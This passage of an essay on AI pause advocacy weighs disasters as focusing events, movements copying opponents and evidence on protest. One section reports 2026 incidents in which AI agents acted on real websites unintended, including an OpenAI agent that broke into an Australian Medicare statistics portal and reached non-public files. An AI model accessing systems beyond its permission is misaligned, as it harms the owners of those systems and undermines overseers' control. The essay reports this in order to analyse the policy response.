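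Many focusing events still don't change policy. School shootings in the United States repeatedly bring the issue back to Congress, but each side uses the attention to promote its own explanation, and the law usually stays the same. Single events also seem to matter less than an accumulation of them. However, DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 was not a focusing event in this sense, because it arrived gradually, struck everywhere and lasted a long time. The fact that governments learned so little from the pandemic may therefore be weak evidence that they would ignore an AI disaster.

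#### Thalidomide

The American drug law of 1962 shows how much a prepared policy matters. Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in dozens of countries gave to pregnant women for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies. The United States recorded only 17 affected births. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to approve the drug because the evidence for its safety was too weak, though the manufacturer had already sent tablets to more than 1,200 doctors.

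Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly because he thought medicines cost too much and their advertisements misled people. His bill was losing support by 1962, and to revive it he told the press about thalidomide that July, as Tantibanchachai recounts in *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Kefauver added safety provisions that FDA officials had drafted, and both houses of Congress passed the bill unanimously on 2 October. Until then, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA didn't object in time. The new law required companies to wait for approval and prove in controlled studies that the drug worked, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012).

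Requiring proof that drugs work would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because it was an effective sedative. Congress adopted that requirement because Kefauver's reform was available when the public was angry about thalidomide. Pause advocates could find this encouraging, since it suggests that a disaster can help pass a policy much broader than the failure that prompted it. They could also note that the disaster happened mostly abroad and that the reform passed without anyone having to make such a disaster more likely.

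Accelerationists would point to the fall in drug approvals that followed. The FDA had been approving an average of 46.2 new drugs a year, and over the next decade it approved 15.7 a year, about two-thirds fewer. Some of the missing drugs were presumably useless, but critics have argued ever since that the law also kept good medicines from patients. The requirement is still in force more than sixty years later. Its effect is close to the lasting slowdown that accelerationists should fear, according to the switching argument. Still, the drug industry kept growing. Pause advocates want developers to stop, but a disaster that led to strict testing would give them a policy that many of their opponents could accept.

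#### Deepwater Horizon and East Palestine

Twenty-one years after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon* exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion killed 11 workers, and the well released at least 134 million gallons of oil, about twelve times as much as the tanker had. This time Congress passed no comparable law. A national commission recommended reforms, but it reported in January 2011, almost nine months after the explosion, when control of the House of Representatives had just passed to the other party. Isacks's *Deepwater Horizon Ten Years Later* describes how federal agencies tightened the rules on their own authority and the government won a settlement of more than $20 billion from BP. The Trump administration then weakened the rules, and the Biden administration ordered a review of them.

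The commission also urged oil companies to set up an institute to inspect one another, as nuclear companies had done after Three Mile Island. The nuclear companies had realised that their industry's reputation would "ultimately turn on its lowest-performing members". Accelerationists might find this advice useful. A careless AI company could likewise bring down regulation on careful ones, which is an argument for guardrails that anyone can make openly.

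A prepared bill isn't always enough either. In February 2023 a freight train carrying chemicals derailed at East Palestine, Ohio. Senators from both parties wrote a rail safety bill within weeks, and a Senate committee passed it. Opposition from Republicans and railroad executives then stalled it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Husted, Colleagues Reintroduce Bipartisan Railway Safety Act* (2026). In May 2026 a House committee added the bill to a large transport package with support from the White House (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *After East Palestine crash, a rail safety win but health questions remain*, 2026). It was still not law in late November, when Datoc and Sivak described it as a priority for the incoming Democratic majority (*Rail safety legislation within reach for Senate Democrats*, 2026). The bill may still pass, but after nearly four years and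 a change in control of the Senate, the derailment would be only part of the reason.

### The AI incidents of 2026

The accidents that AI companies disclosed in the autumn of 2026 offer an early test. In most of them, an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, acted on a real website or network in a way its developers had not intended. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Anthropic reported that its Claude models had also taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, and it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

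The case that caused the most political trouble involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines as part of a test broke into a government statistics portal and reached both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* (Mitchell, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the agent had seen aggregate statistics and file names, and that the company had no sign that anyone's personal details were exposed. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, and *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) describes officials as furious about the delay. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, thought the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely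 unacceptable".

By the standards of Birkland's theory, these were weak focusing events. They did little visible harm, they were too numerous to seem rare, and the public heard about them months later from the companies responsible. Governments responded all the same:

- Australia began an urgent review, which Sandle describes in *Australia’s Medicare AI incident exposes growing challenge of controlling autonomous agents* (2026). By November the government was planning tougher controls on AI, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).
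- The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Reuters, relaying a Bloomberg report, said on 4 December that the Commission might open formal investigations that same month.
- On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI's risks within a year, with independent oversight. Al Jazeera reported his appeal in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

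The Commission had the most power to respond to the incidents because the EU had already passed its AI Act in 2024. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Some lawyers think that the law exempts research and that the exemption covers the tests in question, so the law may not fully apply. Australia had to start with a review, and internal messages in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show delays and worries among its officials. The UN has no AI law or inspectors, so Guterres can only make requests.

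None of these measures stops or slows the development of more capable models. It is too early to call that a failure, since Congress took 17 months to respond to the *Exxon Valdez* spill. But the early responses concern containment, testing and disclosure. Such rules would make another breach less likely while companies go on building, and hardly anyone who wants a pause would be satisfied with them.

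#### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the dangers of AI surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, then estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he judged the company's current models to be low-risk.

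If one employee can draw that much attention to a warning by leaving his job and explaining why, pause advocates can reach the public without an accident that hurts people. The comparison with the Medicare breach is imperfect because both became news in the same month, as did the chief executives' calls for slower development, and each story may have made people more interested in the others.

Officials are also obliged to investigate a break-in at a public agency, which has a victim, a culprit and a list of files, whereas they can discuss the prediction in a resignation letter for as long as they like. However, Coxon's warning was about extinction, the danger that pause advocates most want people to understand. People who read about the Medicare breach could reasonably conclude instead that AI companies need better computer security.

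### Whether opinion was already moving

In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that majorities in both parties said "too fast". In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), from Our World in Data, reached that conclusion by comparing five surveys.

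The AP-NORC figures came out two weeks after the news about Medicare, but they can't show whether the incidents changed people's minds. A single poll measures only what people think at the time, and the five surveys in Our World in Data's comparison used different questions. To detect a change, pollsters have to ask the same question before and after.

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans for several years whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. In 2021, 37% were more concerned than excited. The figure was 38% in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, and 52% by August 2023. It was 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. So the largest shift in the series took place within eight months and without a disaster. In that time, millions of people tried a chatbot for the first time, and prominent researchers began to warn in public that AI might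 kill everyone. The series can't show which mattered more.

Many people also wanted AI to slow down well before the accidents of 2026. In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, commissioned a YouGov poll in which 72% of American voters preferred to slow the development of AI and 8% preferred to speed it up. AP-NORC's 2026 figure is lower, but its question was worded differently and an advocacy group chose the 2023 question, so the gap doesn't mean that support has fallen. There is also no sign of the surge in support that a believer in warning shots might expect.

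A deadly accident could still move opinion where a break-in at a statistics portal did not. But most Americans already say that AI is developing too fast, so an accident could change the minds of only the minority who don't. Pause advocates would need it to make people care more, enough to affect how they vote or whether they join a campaign, and none of these polls measures that.

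## Movements that copied their opponents

Political movements try to turn opinions into votes and members, and they have often learned how to do it from their opponents. In most of the well-known cases, they adopted a rival's methods and kept their own demand. In a few, they came closer to what Petillo's essay proposes by granting part of what the other side wanted, or by helping to make things worse in the hope that the result would win people over.

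### What the theory predicts

Sociologists began to study opposing movements together in the 1980s, and much of the later work builds on an article that David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg published in 1996. *Strange Bedfellows* (Dorf and Tarrow, 2014) summarises the article's argument that a countermovement tends to appear when a movement shows signs of winning, its success threatens some group, and that group can find influential allies. From then on, each side affects the conditions in which the other works. A side that loses in Congress can go to the states or the courts, and its opponents must decide whether to follow. *Opposing movement strategies in U.S. abortion politics* (Meyer and Staggenborg, 2008) examined newspaper reports from 1959 to 1996 and found that both camps changed strategy in response to what the other did.

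A movement's victory can also help its opponents by mobilising them. *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict* (Staggenborg, 2024) describes how the Supreme Court's legalisation of abortion in 1973 energised opponents of abortion, and how its reversal in 2022 energised supporters of abortion rights. When the Court kept the right in 1992 but allowed more restrictions, both sides quickly declared that they had lost, because a threat attracts recruits.

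New methods also lose their effect. *Tactical Innovation and the Pace of Insurgency* (McAdam, 1983) traces black civil rights activity from 1955 to 1970 through the index of *The New York Times*. Activity peaked when campaigners introduced a new kind of protest and fell when segregationists learned to counter it. In Albany, Georgia, for example, the police chief Laurie Pritchett studied Martin Luther King's methods in 1961. He had his officers arrest marchers without violence in front of the cameras and send them to jails across the region, so the local jail never filled. King left Albany the next year having achieved little.

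On McAdam's account, a group that copies its opponent's method is using one that is no longer surprising against the people who know it best. The only advantage is that opponents who depend on the method themselves will find it awkward to outlaw.

Allies also learn from each other more easily than enemies do. Between 1960 and 1995, American protest groups picked up new methods by working together, more readily when they already shared some methods. In *Tactical Innovation in Protest*, Dan Wang analysed more than 23,000 protest events from those years and found that events spanning different movements tended to combine methods in new ways. Opposing movements hardly ever hold events together, so they have to copy a march or lawsuit without seeing the preparation behind it.

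No protest method belongs to just one movement, as Doherty and Hayes (2018) point out in *Tactics and Strategic Action*. In December 1971 some 5,000 women marched through Santiago banging empty pots to protest against food shortages under Chile's socialist president, Salvador Allende. In the 1980s Chileans banged pots against Augusto Pinochet, the general who had overthrown him. But Doherty and Hayes think groups find it hard to change how they protest, because members see their methods as an expression of who they are and what they think is right. PauseAI and Stop AI split over civil disobedience, even though they had much more in common with each other than either has with e/acc.

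Money can also affect whether a movement is able to sustain the tactics it copies. *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements* (Laschever and Meyer, 2021) compared 26 American gun control groups with 29 gun rights groups between 1945 and 2015. Both sides grew during policy fights and after focusing events, but the gun rights groups had steadier income and kept growing for longer. A poor movement that copies a rich one's permanent lobbying office may have to close it when the public loses interest.

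All of this suggests that a movement's first attempt to copy a rival will be clumsy. Later attempts may be better, since Oliver and Myers's *The Coevolution of Social Movements* describes opponents adapting to each other over many rounds and learning as much from failure as from success.

### Conservative lawyers and the NAACP's example

In the late 1960s, American lawyers on the left developed the public-interest law firm, a charity that goes to court for people who are too poor or too scattered to hire lawyers. Conservatives began to copy it in 1973, when a group of lawyers founded the Pacific Legal Foundation in Sacramento. *Conservative Lawyers and the Contest Over the Meaning of "Public Interest Law"* (Southworth, 2005) draws on interviews with 72 lawyers from conservative and libertarian groups about what happened next.

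The firms of the 1970s copied the name "public-interest law firm", the charitable status and the claim to speak for people without a voice. They took money directly from businesses, which often decided what the firms worked on. Most set up far from Washington, in cities such as Denver and Kansas City, because they believed Washington already had too much power. They seldom brought their own cases and mainly wrote amicus briefs, which are arguments submitted by outsiders to a lawsuit. A lawyer from a liberal firm mocked the Pacific Legal Foundation's claim to be a public-interest law firm.

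Some of the harshest criticism of these firms came from their own side. In the late 1970s the lawyer Michael Horowitz persuaded a conservative foundation to pay for a study of them, and reported that they were adjuncts of business with mostly "appallingly mediocre" staff. Two of the lawyers whom Southworth interviewed described roughly the failures one would expect from people who copy at a distance. One thought the founders had mistaken Ralph Nader, the consumer campaigner, for a windbag with an opinion about everything, and had not noticed that his organisations were specialists, one of which worked only on car safety. Another said the liberal groups' real strength lay in informal lunches with the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, which lawyers in Sacramento could not attend.

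Donors then moved their money. Horowitz's proposals became a blueprint for the firms that followed, according to City Journal's *Unfinished Legal Business*. Those firms specialised, chose their own cases and recruited from the best law schools. The founder of one told Southworth that it had "very, very consciously" patterned itself on the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, which won the school desegregation cases.

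The Institute for Justice, which Clint Bolick and William Mellor founded in 1991, is the best-known example. Ilya Somin explains what they copied in a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, drawing on Steven Teles's 2008 history of the conservative legal movement. Thurgood Marshall of the Legal Defense Fund had preferred clients who were probably innocent, because they would make a better impression on white Americans. Bolick and Mellor likewise looked for homeowners and small traders whom the public would like. They also stopped relying on business donors, some of whom had made earlier firms drop cases that threatened the donors' privileges. In 2005 the institute lost *Kelo v. City of New London*, in which the Supreme Court allowed a city to take people's homes for private development. The decision caused such anger that more than forty states changed their laws, though many of the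 changes were weak.

Somin has worked for the institute without pay. Another contributor to The Volokh Conspiracy, who also admires these firms, thinks Teles passes over some of their missteps. The later firms could also expect a friendlier hearing than conservative lawyers could in 1973, because Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush had appointed hundreds of federal judges by 1992. The lawyers deserve some credit for that, since conservative foundations had paid for efforts to get sympathetic judges appointed, but the friendlier courts make it harder to tell how much the copied methods helped.

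These lawyers campaigned for smaller government throughout. They took about eighteen years to get from first copying their opponents to founding the Institute for Justice. Pause advocates who expect dangerous systems within a few years don't have time to learn that slowly. Leading the Future had an easier start because it shared some donors and staff with the cryptocurrency super PAC it used as a model.

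### From Alinsky to the Tea Party and back

Saul Alinsky, who organised poor neighbourhoods in Chicago, published *Rules for Radicals* in 1971 as a handbook for the left. He taught that people without money can still win if they surprise their opponents, ridicule them and attack a named person instead of an institution. In 2009 the book gained readers among the organisers of the Tea Party, a conservative movement against Barack Obama's spending and health care bill. FreedomWorks, a group that trained Tea Party activists, passed Alinsky's ideas on to the movement's leaders. Bob MacGuffie, a Connecticut activist, cited Alinsky in a memo on how to disrupt a congressman's public meeting. MacGuffie advised people to spread out across the front half of the hall to look more numerous, and to challenge the speaker early to throw him off his script.

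The Tea Party's organisers kept Alinsky's confrontational tactics but dropped his patient work in neighbourhoods. In August 2009, angry crowds filled meetings across the country. Congress still passed the health care law in March 2010, but Republicans gained 63 seats in the House of Representatives that November. Later studies attribute part of the gain to the Tea Party's rallies.

Democrats took the method back after Donald Trump's election. In December 2016 a group of former congressional staff, including Ezra Levin and Leah Greenberg, put a guide called *Indivisible* online. Levin had worked for a Texas congressman whom Tea Party protesters shouted down in 2009. The group condemned the Tea Party's ideas and the threats some of its members had made, but admired its decisions to organise in small local groups that each pressed their own representative, and to concentrate on blocking proposals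 instead of making them.

Thousands of local groups formed within months. In July 2017 the Senate rejected the last version of a bill to repeal Obama's health care law by 51 votes to 49, and the next year Democrats gained about 40 seats in the House. Both results could have other causes, since the law had become more popular by the time Republicans tried to repeal it, and a president's party nearly always loses seats in midterm elections. But the Senate margin was so small that the phone calls and crowded meetings could easily have mattered.

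Levin and his colleagues had a great advantage over the conservative lawyers of the 1970s because they had worked in the offices that the Tea Party was trying to frighten and knew which kinds of pressure had been effective. People who have left AI companies might be able to tell pause advocates which kinds of pressure work on those companies.

The second choice they admired is a worse fit for a pause campaign. Crowds at a public meeting can often frighten a legislator out of voting for a bill, but a treaty requires governments to draft, sign and enforce an agreement, and a movement that specialises in opposition has little practice at bringing that about. The method would suit accelerationists better when they only want Congress to leave AI companies alone, if they could draw the crowds.

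### Sit-ins at abortion clinics

Opponents of abortion took up the sit-in during the 1970s. Some of the first were Catholic pacifists who had learned the method on the left, in protests against the Vietnam War. In the late 1980s Randall Terry's Operation Rescue turned the sit-ins into mass blockades. Protesters sat down in front of clinic doors, went limp when officers came for them and compared themselves to the civil rights movement. In the summer of 1991 police in Wichita, Kansas, made about 2,600 arrests in six weeks.

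Black students who sat down at a lunch counter in 1960 were asking for a meal that the owner refused to sell them. Operation Rescue's members used a similar-looking sit-in to keep patients, many of them frightened, from entering clinics. Staggenborg describes how the blockades also brought out volunteers to defend clinics and escort women inside.

In March 1993 an anti-abortion gunman murdered a doctor, David Gunn, outside a clinic in Florida. In 1994 Congress passed the Freedom of Access to Clinic Entrances Act, which made even a peaceful blockade a federal crime, with up to six months in prison for a first offence. Most protesters had previously faced small fines for trespass. Blockades soon became rare. Many Democrats who voted for the law had cheered the lunch-counter sit-ins, and they avoided the awkwardness by drafting it to cover only clinics and places of worship.

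France reacted faster, and its parliament made obstructing an abortion a crime in January 1993. *Anti-Abortion Activism In The U.S. And France* attributes the method's different results in the two countries partly to their laws and partly to public attitudes toward abortion.

The American anti-abortion movement eventually won in 2022, when the Supreme Court withdrew the right to abortion. Trump had chosen three of the justices with advice from leaders of the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers that students founded in 1981. So the movement's success owed a great deal to the slow legal work that conservatives had copied from liberals, and probably very little to the blockades.

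### When a campaign produces what it opposes

None of these groups asked for what its opponents wanted. But a group's demand can backfire and help its opponents, as in an example Dorf and Tarrow describe.

Until the mid-1990s, the main American gay and lesbian organisations did not treat marriage as a priority, because they had other problems and were afraid of asking for too much. After a court in Hawaii ruled in 1993 that the state might have to let same-sex couples marry, conservative Christian groups pressed for bans, although no state yet allowed same-sex marriage. Congress passed the Defense of Marriage Act in 1996, and many states amended their constitutions to ban same-sex marriage. The bans angered couples who had never been politically active, and these couples pushed the reluctant organisations to fight for marriage. The Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015.

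Dorf and Tarrow interviewed only ten leaders. Three couples had already sued Hawaii for the right to marry in 1991, before the bans. The conservative campaign also won most of its votes for over a decade, and same-sex marriage might have come without it, perhaps later.

Even if the bans did help, a supporter of same-sex marriage in 1996 would have been foolish to campaign for them. The backlash came from couples who openly wanted to marry, and it would have had fewer people behind it if some of them had lobbied for a ban instead. If harsh or reckless AI policy ever provokes a backlash, that too will need people who are openly asking for the alternative.

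### Giving opponents part of what they want

Companies often adopt part of their critics' demand to avoid having to accept all of it. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett published a model of this in 2000. Suppose a strict pollution law is worth 50 to people living near some factories, and a successful campaign for it would cost them 20 in time and money, for a net gain of 30. If the firms voluntarily clean up by an amount worth slightly more than 30 to the neighbours, the neighbours have no reason to campaign, and the firms avoid the rest of the clean-up.

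Maxwell and his colleagues then looked at releases of toxic chemicals across American states around 1990. Firms cut their releases more in states where conservation groups had more members, as the model predicts if membership is a fair measure of the threat of regulation.

Video games are a clearer example, though only one case. In December 1993 senators held hearings on violent games and threatened to create a federal ratings commission. The industry set up its own ratings board in 1994, and Congress dropped the matter.

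Firms do this in public, and it is a modest form of the accelerationists' half of the switching argument. But how much they concede depends on how strong the other side is. If the neighbours could campaign for 5 instead of 20, the firms would have to offer more than 45. By the same reasoning, AI companies have most reason to accept guardrails while somebody is credibly demanding something stricter. Pause advocates who switched to campaigning for speed would remove that reason, and might lose the guardrails as well as the pause.

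#### Reagan and the nuclear freeze

Politicians can adopt an opponent's goal without accepting the opponent's demand. By 1982 Randall Forsberg's campaign for a nuclear freeze was one of the largest movements in American history. In June about a million people rallied for disarmament in New York. That autumn ten states voted on the freeze, and all but Arizona approved it. The measures had no legal force, but they put pressure on President Reagan, who was overseeing a large military build-up and had suggested that people hostile to America were manipulating the campaign.

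On 23 March 1983, Ronald Reagan asked scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His proposal, the Strategic Defense Initiative, was a shield that would destroy missiles in flight. It let him share the nuclear freeze campaigners' hope of ending the nuclear threat while he kept building the weapons they wanted to stop. Some of his advisers saw it as an answer to the freeze campaign. Historians disagree about how far Reagan saw it that way, because he had wanted a missile defence for years and seems to have sincerely hated nuclear weapons.

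The House still passed a freeze resolution six weeks after the speech, by 278 votes to 149. But the resolution was not binding, and the Senate rejected its own version. In 1984 Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze, and the movement faded. The United States spent about $30 billion on the shield over the next decade but did not build a working one.

Some of the movement's supporters count the episode as a partial victory. Reagan softened his language about the Soviet Union in 1984, and in 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles, which went further than a freeze would have. Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 may have mattered more than any American campaign. Either way, Reagan gave up little by talking like his opponents, and an accelerationist politician could do the same by promising that faster development will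 produce the tools to make AI safe.

### Making things worse in order to make them better

The case for pause advocates adopting accelerationists' tactics has a longer and unhappier history than the reverse. People who tried something similar expected a crisis to force the change they wanted, so they worked to hasten it.

#### Cloward and Piven

In May 1966 Richard Cloward and Frances Fox Piven of Columbia University published a plan to end poverty in *The Nation*. They estimated that for every American who received welfare, at least one more was entitled to it but did not claim it. They argued that if campaigners helped all these people apply, the cost would overwhelm city and state budgets. The Democratic Party would then have to rescue its quarrelling supporters in the cities, which they expected it to do by guaranteeing every family a minimum income.

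Part of this came true. A national movement of welfare recipients formed, and the number of people receiving the main family benefit rose from about 4 million in 1965 to about 11 million in 1974, though court rulings and migration to the cities also contributed. In 1969 a Republican president, Richard Nixon, proposed a guaranteed income of $1,600 a year for a family of four. The House passed his bill, but it failed in the Senate, where conservatives considered it too generous and the welfare recipients' own organisation considered it inadequate. Resentment of the enlarged welfare rolls lasted much longer than the chance of reform, and in 1996 Bill Clinton signed a law that ended the federal guarantee of aid to poor families.

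The plan was more honest and much less harmful than a campaign for reckless AI would be, since its immediate effect was to get poor people money they were already legally entitled to. Its weak point was the step from crisis to reform, because others could respond to the crisis with different welfare policies.

#### The Republican primaries of 2022

American Democrats had better luck in 2022, when they spent money to help hard-line candidates win Republican primaries because they expected such candidates to be easier to beat in November. *The Washington Post* counted nearly $19 million in such spending by September. The advertisements looked like attacks. In Michigan, the Democrats' House campaign committee paid more than $400,000 for one that called John Gibbs too conservative for the district and stressed his closeness to Trump, which appealed to many Republican voters. Gibbs narrowly beat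 Peter Meijer, one of the ten House Republicans who had voted to impeach Trump, and then lost to a Democrat in November.

Six of the candidates Democrats helped this way won their primaries, and all six lost in November. These results are the best modern evidence that helping the people you fear can work.

But all six could have lost even if backing them was a bad bet. Suppose that a moderate Republican would have had a 60% chance of winning one of these seats and that, from the Democrats' point of view, a hard-liner in office would do three times as much harm. Backing the hard-liner then makes sense only if his chance of winning is below 20%. If each of the six had exactly a 20% chance, and the races were independent, all six would still lose about a quarter of the time. An April 2015 memo prepared for Hillary Clinton's allies, and later leaked, suggested building up three Republican presidential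 candidates, including Donald Trump, because they seemed too extreme to win. There is no good evidence that the memo helped him, but it shows how badly professionals can misjudge who is unelectable.

#### The German Communists

From 1929 the German Communist Party followed the Communist International in Moscow in calling the Social Democrats "social fascists" and the main enemy of the workers. Communists had reasons to hate the Social Democrats. A Social Democratic government had used right-wing militias against them in 1919, and in May 1929 police under a Social Democratic chief killed about thirty people in Berlin when Communists defied a ban on marches.

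The policy led the party to help the Nazis more than once. In August 1931 it backed a referendum to bring down the Social Democratic government of Prussia. The nationalist right had launched the referendum and the Nazis supported it, but it failed. In November 1932 Communists and Nazis jointly ran a transport strike in Berlin. Many Communists expected a Nazi government to collapse quickly and open the way to revolution. The Communist deputy Hermann Remmele told parliament in October 1931 that his party was not afraid of the fascists, because they would exhaust themselves sooner than any other government.

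In the November 1932 election, the Social Democrats and Communists together won about 37% of the vote and the Nazis 33%. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. Within weeks his government had effectively banned the Communist Party and was arresting thousands of its members. The party's leader, Ernst Thälmann, spent eleven years in prison before the Nazis shot him.

A united left might not have stopped Hitler. The Social Democrats distrusted the Communists just as deeply, and Hitler took office through a deal among conservatives rather than by winning a majority. But the Communist Party was plainly wrong to expect that a disaster would discredit those who caused it and leave their opponents free to act. Pause advocates who hoped for an AI disaster would be making the same assumption about the systems and companies they fear.

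### How the cases compare

Of the four groups that copied a method, three got at least part of what they wanted: the conservative lawyers after a long delay, the Tea Party in the 2010 elections, and Indivisible when the repeal bill failed. The fourth group, the clinic blockaders, provoked a new federal law that helped their opponents. Results were more mixed in the cases closer to switching demands.

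| Case | Open about the plan? | Time before the result was clear | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-game makers rate their own games | Yes | About a year | No federal ratings commission |
| Reagan promises a missile shield | Partly, as his motives are disputed | About two years | The build-up continued and the freeze campaign faded |
| Cloward and Piven's plan | Yes | About six years | Welfare grew, but no guaranteed income |
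| Democrats help hard-line Republicans | No | A few months | All six nominees lost |
| Communists treat Social Democrats as the main enemy | Yes | About four years | The Nazis destroyed the party |

Conceding something to opponents worked in both cases where somebody tried it. Deliberately making things worse worked in one case out of three, the one with the shortest wait and a fixed end. The Democrats knew that voters would decide the outcome on 8 November 2022, and if they had misjudged, there would have been a few bad officials until a later election. A pause group that campaigned for faster AI would have no such date, and no later election could correct the harm it risks. In both respects, its position would be closer to that of the Communists.

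These cases are a biased sample, however. iRevolutions (2009), a blog on protest and technology, notes that research on social movements favours the ones that succeed. Most groups that copied a rival's method and failed left no history, so the true success rate is surely lower than three in four.

For switching, the bias could run in either direction. Disasters and scandals are memorable, and Cloward and Piven's article owes much of its present fame to the broadcaster Glenn Beck, who from 2009 presented it to his viewers as a plot to destroy America. A group that secretly campaigned for its opponents' demand and got what it wanted would have good reason never to admit it. But quiet failures would be as hard to trace as quiet successes, and historians have no way to count either.

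## What protest achieves, and the protests against AI companies

Researchers can measure some of what follows a protest because protests take place in public on known dates, while secret campaigns leave few records. In their studies, large peaceful rallies do fairly well, violence does badly, and blockades and other disruptive tactics have mixed results. Nearly all of this research concerns movements much bigger than the one against AI.

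### Four different effects

In the comments on *Explaining the Joke*, a reader challenged Petillo about disruptive protest. PauseAI avoids it, but Petillo had summarised the views of Roger Hallam, who co-founded the British climate groups Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil. Hallam isn't worried when people say they support the cause but hate the methods, because he thinks only their support for the cause matters. He expects the few people who like the methods to make the best recruits. He thinks the authorities must then either ignore the protesters, whose numbers keep growing, or overreact and win them sympathy.

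The reader replied that people might have supported the cause more before the protest than after it, and cited experiments by the psychologists Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff. In one, people who read about a moderate protest gave the movement an average support score of 3.07, compared with 2.60 from people who read about an extreme one.

Petillo answered that support for a movement, support for its cause and recruitment of new activists are different things. He cared more about support for the cause and recruitment, but most of the experiments' questions were about the movement. He conceded that an experiment on protests against Donald Trump had also found some harm to the cause, but wondered whether that would happen with AI, where public concern is broad and lukewarm rather than polarised.

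His list leaves out policy, which a pause depends on. A blockade could make a group less popular, leave opinions about AI unchanged, bring in fifty volunteers and change no legislator's vote. Whether it worked would depend on which of those results someone counted.

### Rain and the Tea Party

It's hard to tell whether a protest changes anything, because people hold big rallies in places that already agree with them. If a town with a large Tea Party rally later votes Republican, the rally may have had nothing to do with it. Ideally, researchers would choose at random which towns held protests. In an interview with Science News about *What the 1960s civil rights protests can teach us about fighting racism*, the political scientist Omar Wasow said this would take "godlike powers", so he and others use rain as a substitute for random assignment.

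Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, applied the method to 15 April 2009, when between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended Tea Party rallies across the United States. Rain kept some people at home. After adjusting for how often it usually rains in each county in April, whether it rains there on one particular day is close to random. Madestam and colleagues compared counties that had at least a tenth of an inch of rain that day with counties that stayed dry, and the differences were still visible a year and a half later.

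| Effect | Dry places compared with rainy ones |
|---|---|
| Support for the group | Strong support for the Tea Party was about 6 percentage points higher (the average was 12%) |
| Support for the cause | Opposition to raising taxes on incomes above $250,000 was about 6 points higher |
| Recruitment | There were about 13% more local organisers, and roughly twice as many people came to the next year's rallies |
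| Elections | The Republican share of the vote in 2010 was about 1.5 points higher |
| Policy | Members of Congress cast about one more conservative vote out of 24 in 2010 |

In dry counties, the good weather brought out about 0.08% more of the population to protest, and Republican votes were higher by 1.04% of the population. That is between 12 and 13 extra Republican votes for each extra protester. Democratic votes hardly changed, so the rallies probably got conservatives to vote rather than converting their opponents.

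Nationwide, that would come to between 3.2 and 5.8 million votes. The estimate has a wide margin of error, and at the low end each protester brought only about four votes.

Madestam and colleagues think the rallies mattered because people met there. Many local Tea Party groups began with strangers who got to know each other at a rally and then kept holding meetings, raising money and knocking on doors. The researchers doubt that politicians were simply learning from the crowds how angry voters were, because the gap between dry and rainy districts should then have shrunk as better information arrived, and it didn't.

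### How rain can mislead

The 12-vote estimate assumes that rain affected the election only by keeping protesters at home. If rain also affected the election in some other way, the estimate wrongly credits that effect to the protesters. Mellon's *Rain, rain, go away* reviews 289 studies that use weather and identifies 194 possible problems of this kind. Social scientists have used rain to study many different things, and each study gives readers a reason to doubt the others because it suggests another effect rain might have.

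A second problem is that neighbouring counties get the same rain. One storm can cover several hundred counties with similar politics, and if that region happens to be moving left, the rain will seem to be the cause. Gelman (2017), a statistician, therefore thinks the Tea Party study is closer to having 5 or 10 independent observations than 2,758. In simulations for *Spurious Weather Effects* (2015), standard tests detected nonexistent effects in up to 99% of cases. *Historical Weather Reveals Bigger Uncertainty in Rainfall's Effect on Turnout* reruns a well-known American election study with 73 years of real weather patterns and warns that the usual methods can make such results look too certain.

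Researchers can check for both problems by running the same calculation with rain on days when nobody protested. Madestam and colleagues did this for April days from 1980 to 2008, and none of those days produced a combined effect as large as the day of the rallies. A study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests did much worse on this check. Rain in six of the nine other periods it tested appeared to affect the presidential election, including one period about a month before the protests began.

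In *Do Protests Work?*, Michael Dickens (2025) describes that failure and leaves the Black Lives Matter study out of his calculations. Gelman doesn't rely much on the Tea Party study's exact numbers either, but he finds its explanation believable because people who study protest in other ways have also concluded that it works by mobilising activists.

### Peaceful and violent protest in the 1960s

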